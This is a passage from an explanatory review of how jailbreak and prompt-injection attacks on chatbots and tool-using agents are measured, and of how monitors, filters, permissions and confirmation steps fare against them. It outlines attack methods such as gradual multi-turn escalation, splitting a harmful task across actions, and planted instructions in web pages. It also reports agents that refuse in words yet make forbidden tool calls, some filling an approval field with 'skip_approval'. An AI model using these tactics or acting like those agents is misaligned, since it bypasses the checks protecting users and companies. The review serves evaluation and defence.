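| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0–1% | 5.0% |

On average, the single-turn defences barely helped. The mean ASR was 13.3% without any of them and between 10.7% and 16.0% with them. Most of these defences target attacks that contain strange strings of characters, but the prompts in the audit are fluent role-plays and stories. Changing a few letters or faithfully paraphrasing such a prompt doesn't remove the harmful request. The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 checks.

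#### Whether the defences made models less safe

Each of the five single-turn defences raised the ASR of at least one model, and the ASR rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest increase was on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos make it harder for the model to recognise a request it should refuse. In a single comparison, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but it is less surprising as the largest increase among 30 comparisons.

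If the defences work as Pratap and colleagues describe, they can't have caused five of the 11 increases. Erase-and-Check and perplexity filtering either block a prompt or leave it unchanged, so neither can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet DeepSeek-R1's ASR rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Random variation between runs or some unreported difference in the setup must have caused these five increases, and could also explain some of the other six. The audit gives good reason to doubt that these defences help against fluent attacks, but much weaker evidence that they do harm.

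#### Single-turn scores and conversations

Pratap and colleagues conclude that single-turn results did not predict multi-turn outcomes for any of the six models. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but three-quarters of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Four models had the same perfect single-turn score, yet their multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%. Extending the conclusion to all six models seems too strong, though, because Granite's two scores differ by only four points and OLMo's by five.

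The two columns differ in more than the number of turns. The multi-turn rates come from 1,000 conversations per model, not from the 100 single prompts, and the monitor was on in all of those conversations. Without results for the same conversations with the monitor off, the 42.1% average doesn't show whether the monitor helped.

The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak, or 12.1%. Pratap and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 15.1%, but they measured it on failed attacks, not ordinary chats. An alarm that stopped an attack in time would therefore count as false. The 15.1% can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would interrupt an innocent user, or to conclude that it flags harmless chats more often than successful attacks.

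Other conversation filters may do much better. The researchers had to choose the monitor's decision rule themselves, and its original developers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. In Xin and colleagues' study, only 4% of Crescendo's gradually escalating attacks on GPT-4o passed Llama Guard, so the product ASR was 4% or less, compared with 43% for the model alone. The audit also left out output classifiers, which could catch these attacks because the harmful content has to appear in the answer, however the request is worded.

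### When a bare-model score is close to the product's

The two scores are the same for an open-weight model without a filter and close for a commercial product whose filters are off or cover other topics. Anthropic's classifiers detect weapons information, so they would do little to stop a request for help with a romance scam.

An overall average can hide the value of a filter that covers only some topics. Suppose a model has an ASR of 43% across many kinds of harm, and a tenth of its harmful answers concern weapons. A filter that stops 95% of the weapons answers and nothing else lowers the overall ASR only to 38.9%. Judged by that average, the filter seems to hardly work, even though it stops nearly all the most dangerous answers. Testers should therefore report bare-model and product scores separately for each kind of harm.

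The bare-model score overstates the risk most when a filter can check for something exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an output filter that compares each response with a fixed list of secrets, such as passwords, that the model must not reveal. None of 15,000 attacks got a secret past it, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. People can word harmful instructions in endless ways, so no such list exists for them. Filters for those instructions have to rely on judgement and will make mistakes.

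Evading a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had beaten the older classifiers and applied them to harmless but difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A harmful answer that reaches the user this way may contain errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, so even the product ASR can overstate how much help an attacker gets. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

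## What tools, retrieval and agents change

A chatbot can only write text, but many products also let the model act. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A jailbroken chatbot might write a fraudulent email, while a jailbroken agent could also find victims and send it to them. The judge therefore has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

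Extra steps can help either the attacker or the defence. Some harms, such as leaking a confidential file, may take only one bad action, so each step gives the attacker another chance, much like a repeated jailbreak attempt. With an independent 20% chance of a bad action at each of five steps, the chance of harm is 67%. Other harms require every step to succeed. A fraud that needs research, forged documents and a payment fails if the agent stops at any stage. If the harm requires all five steps, and the agent has an independent 20% chance of refusing or making a fatal mistake at each, the chance of harm is 33%.

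Some actions are harmful only in combination. Entering a password is normal, for example, but repeatedly guessing someone else's is not. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that an agent fails if it makes more than three such guesses. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful task across several actions, as they can across the turns of a conversation.

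### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the model's context. Like web browsing, it exposes the model to text that neither the user nor the company wrote. A third party can hide instructions in that text, as in the prompt injection described earlier. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

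The agent should also respond differently to the two attacks. It should refuse a user who asks it to steal passwords. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to steal passwords, the agent should write the summary and ignore the instruction. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score for resisting both attacks, but it would fail the innocent user who wanted the summary. A single success rate that mixes the two attacks is therefore hard to interpret. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested only malicious users and left planted instructions to other benchmarks.

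Outside text could also weaken refusals by making the context longer, even if it contains no planted instructions. Kumar and colleagues tested this by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before harmful chat requests. Gemini 1.5 complied more often, but the other seven models did not.

### Compliance and completed harm

An agent that agrees to a harmful task may still fail at it. AgentHarm measures both refusal and performance, using 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Variants with less detail or a hint about the first tool bring the total to 440. Each task needs two to eight different tools, all harmless imitations. The user sends one message, and the agent then works alone.

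The harm score comes from a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the correct address. Partly completed tasks earn partial credit, so a harm score of 60% doesn't mean the agent completed 60% of the tasks. Most checks are fixed rules, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic.

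These are some of the 2024 results without a jailbreak:

| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score, all tasks | Harm score, tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini have almost the same harm score for different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost no tasks but often called tools in the wrong order or with made-up inputs. GPT-4o mini refused more than a fifth of the tasks and performed better on the rest. If a developer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more capable without improving its refusals, its harm score would probably rise.

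A jailbreak doesn't necessarily make an agent less capable. With a reusable jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 16.7% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. Its harm score on the tasks it didn't refuse was 81.9%, and it scored 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. By contrast, the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. But AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, and its simulated tools make them easier still, so a loss of ability might not show.

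Whether an agent completes a harmful task also depends on the environment. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-4o web agent on ten harmful requests, three times each. On imitation websites, it acted without objection in 14 of the 30 runs and completed the harmful task in 10. On real websites, it refused outright in only three runs but completed just one task, because the pages were too complex for it. The agent would therefore appear more dangerous on real websites if measured by refusals, but much safer if measured by completed harm. That safety came from the agent's lack of skill, so it may not last as models improve.

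Coding agents show a similar gap. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average, and that the rate reached roughly 75% in projects with several files. At most a third of the outputs could run as programs without further work.

### The same model as chatbot and as agent

Researchers often claim that turning a model into an agent amplifies the weaknesses it has as a chatbot. Ideally, they would test this by sending the same request to the same model with and without tools. Most comparisons use the same model, but several change the request as well as the tools.

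#### Studies that reword the request

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models as chatbots on 100 harmful requests and as browser agents on 100 matching tasks. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% of the tasks as an agent. Agents built on the other models attempted between 10% and 67% of the tasks, with Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus among the lowest. These percentages count attempts, whether or not the agent achieved the harm.

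The study reworded requests as little as possible, but an agent needs details that a chatbot doesn't. For example, a request to write a manipulative email became a task to send one to a named address. The agent also saw a web page and could take up to ten steps, whereas the chatbot wrote one reply. Some agents refused several times in a row and then began the task anyway, so part of the increase may come from extra attempts. If GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of starting at each of ten steps, it would start about 72% of tasks. The match with the observed 74% is probably a coincidence. Still, the study controlled for long context and the presence of tools, but not for the number of steps.

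The survey also compares GPT-4o's 12% with a figure of 100% for the agent under "an ensemble of attacks". Even more conditions differ in this comparison, because the 100% counts a task if the agent attempted it after a plain request or any of four kinds of jailbreak, while the 12% covers plain requests alone.

Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote chat versions of some AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent tasks. The three Claude models also refused more in chat, but only by about seven percentage points. With a jailbreak template, the gap grew to 43 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reversed for Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 72.7% in chat and 90.9% as an agent. The sample was small. The paper reports 76 tasks, but all the published rates are multiples of 1/44, which suggests there were 44. If so, a seven-point gap is a difference of three tasks.

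Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use on a larger scale, with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request has a chat version, a version that names specific tools and a version that adds pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules decide whether a tool call is forbidden, for instance because it asks for protected data or lacks a required approval. The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when the model had tools. These are the results without added pressure:

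| Model | Requests not refused in chat | Requests that led to a forbidden call | Forbidden calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column shows that a model may refuse a request in chat but still act on it with tools. The column can't show the opposite change because it leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat but declined with tools. The first two columns include all requests, and for three of the five models, the share of requests with a forbidden call is lower than the share not refused in chat.

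Those three models aren't necessarily safer as agents. A chat reply can avoid a refusal without being very harmful, and a model may make no forbidden call simply because it rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but broke a rule every time it did. The results support the claim that refusals often fail to carry over from chat to agents, but they don't show that adding tools always increases total harmful behaviour.

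#### Studies that keep the request the same

Chiang and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests as a chatbot and as a web agent, adding the agent's components in stages. The chatbot refused in all 30 runs, while the full agent refused outright in 16. Refusals fell by two when the user's goal moved into the system prompt, by six more when the model generated actions step by step, and by another six when it received a history of its actions and observations. The overall drop is convincing, but the contribution of each component is not, because the test used only ten different requests and the reportedly "significant" effect of moving the goal rests on two runs.

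*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most tightly controlled comparison. It kept the model and the request the same and added to the context a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications of the available tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Some of the chatbot's refusals might have been replies that it had no means of doing the task, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large fall.

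To find the cause, Pan and colleagues looked for a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama the results were:

| Context | AUROC |
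|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| With role description | 0.933 |
| With tool instructions as well | 0.891 |
| With tool specifications as well | 0.740 |
| Chatbot with harmless text of similar length | 0.916 |

Tool specifications had the largest effect, and length alone had little. The format of the specifications, usually brackets and labelled fields, mattered more than their content. Rewriting the same information as ordinary text raised the AUROC to 0.885, while keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Qwen and Mistral models showed a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act.

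Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with imitation tools refused about as well as ordinary chatbots. Their models were mostly large commercial ones, whereas Pan and colleagues ran this analysis on three small open models. The AUROC results also describe an internal signal, and the refusal rate may fall by a different amount. In Gupta and colleagues' study, restoring a similar signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

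The best evidence here suggests a smaller effect for newer models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that accept images as well as text, with and without tools, on three sets of harmful requests. Every model refused less often with tools on every set, but the rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Agent layers seem to weaken refusals fairly consistently, but no standard multiplier converts a chat score into an agent score.

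### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent that writes "I can't help with that" may still make a forbidden tool call, so a judge can't safely treat the refusal as the end of an attack, as it reasonably could in a chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and counted how often a model did both in the same interaction. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 211 of its 266 text refusals (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for a Claude model.

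A system prompt that stressed safety greatly reduced the problem, but 219 cases remained across the six models. A model with no such cases isn't necessarily safe, because it may never have refused. The share of interactions without any forbidden call is a better overall measure.

### Multi-turn attacks on agents

AgentHarm gives the user only one message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) turns its tasks into conversations using an automated attacker called STING. Conley and Chang cite this work as extending multi-turn testing to agents. In STING, one model invents a harmless-looking character and divides the harmful task into stages. Another model talks to the agent as that character, while two judges report whether the agent refused and whether it finished the current stage. If the agent refuses, the attacker tries a different message.

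Talokar and colleagues used 176 prompts based on 44 tasks. Each plan, or strategy, allowed up to ten turns, and the attacker could try up to ten strategies. These are the harm scores:

| Agent's model | Single prompt | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
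| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

Both sides of this comparison are agents, so it measures the effect of a multi-turn attack, not of adding tools. The multi-turn side also gets more chances, because its score is the highest from any of five strategies. In AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the same jailbreak five times and kept the best result, which raised the harm scores of three models by 13 to 23 points. The five-strategy gains for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no larger than that, although the models and attacks differ. The gains for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 are larger and harder to attribute to repetition.

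Adding turns doesn't always make an attack more effective. X-Teaming, a multi-turn method designed for chatbots, scored lower than the single prompts against all five agents. A method for keeping a chatbot talking about a harmful subject apparently works poorly for getting an agent to complete a sequence of tool calls.

Talokar and colleagues also propose a measure that takes the attempt budget into account. If D(s) is the share of requests on which the attacker has succeeded by strategy s, and S is the maximum number of strategies,

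RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

Suppose two agents each fail on 60% of requests within ten strategies, so both have an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. Their restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) would be 6.0 if all the failures came on the first strategy and 0.6 if they all came on the tenth.

### Permissions, confirmation steps and logs

A company can limit what an agent can do, regardless of the model's output. Some of the forbidden calls in Gupta and colleagues' test left out an approval number or filled the field with a phrase such as "skip_approval". A payment system that checked approval numbers would reject those calls. Gupta and colleagues rightly count them as model failures, but not all of them would cause harm in a well-designed product.

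An agent might try to act on 40 of 100 harmful requests, but 30 of those 40 might require a payment it has no permission to make. Its compliance rate would be 40%, but it could complete at most 10% of the requests. Anyone testing the whole product should report both figures, because the same agent could complete more of the harmful requests if a customer gave it wider permissions.

How well a confirmation step works depends on who the attacker is. If a web page instructs an agent to send money to a stranger, asking the user to approve the payment may stop the attack, provided the user reads the request. A malicious user would approve their own harmful action, so someone else, such as a manager, would have to confirm it. AgentHarm's system prompt includes an instruction not to ask follow-up questions, so its scores are for agents without a confirmation step.

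After a harmful action, logs of tool calls give a company precise evidence for stopping the next one. A rule can check a tool's name and inputs without interpreting a long conversation. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, which suggests that similar rules could check calls before they take effect. But the researchers validated the rules on the same runs, so the false-alarm rate in a new product might be higher.

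The model can also review a request before being given access to tools. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that shows the model the tool specifications as ordinary text and asks whether the request is safe. If the model answers yes, the agent continues with the usual format. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and the success rate of planted instructions fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. A similar check that kept the structured format worked less well, so the gain didn't come only from asking the model twice.

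A protective system prompt is simpler, but its effect varies between models. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a prompt with safety rules reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into forbidden calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Talokar and colleagues found that a safety prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's harm score under multi-turn attack by 37.3% on average across seven languages, but also lowered its score on harmless tasks by 5.8%. Unlike a permission that the payment system enforces, these prompts rely on the model to follow them.
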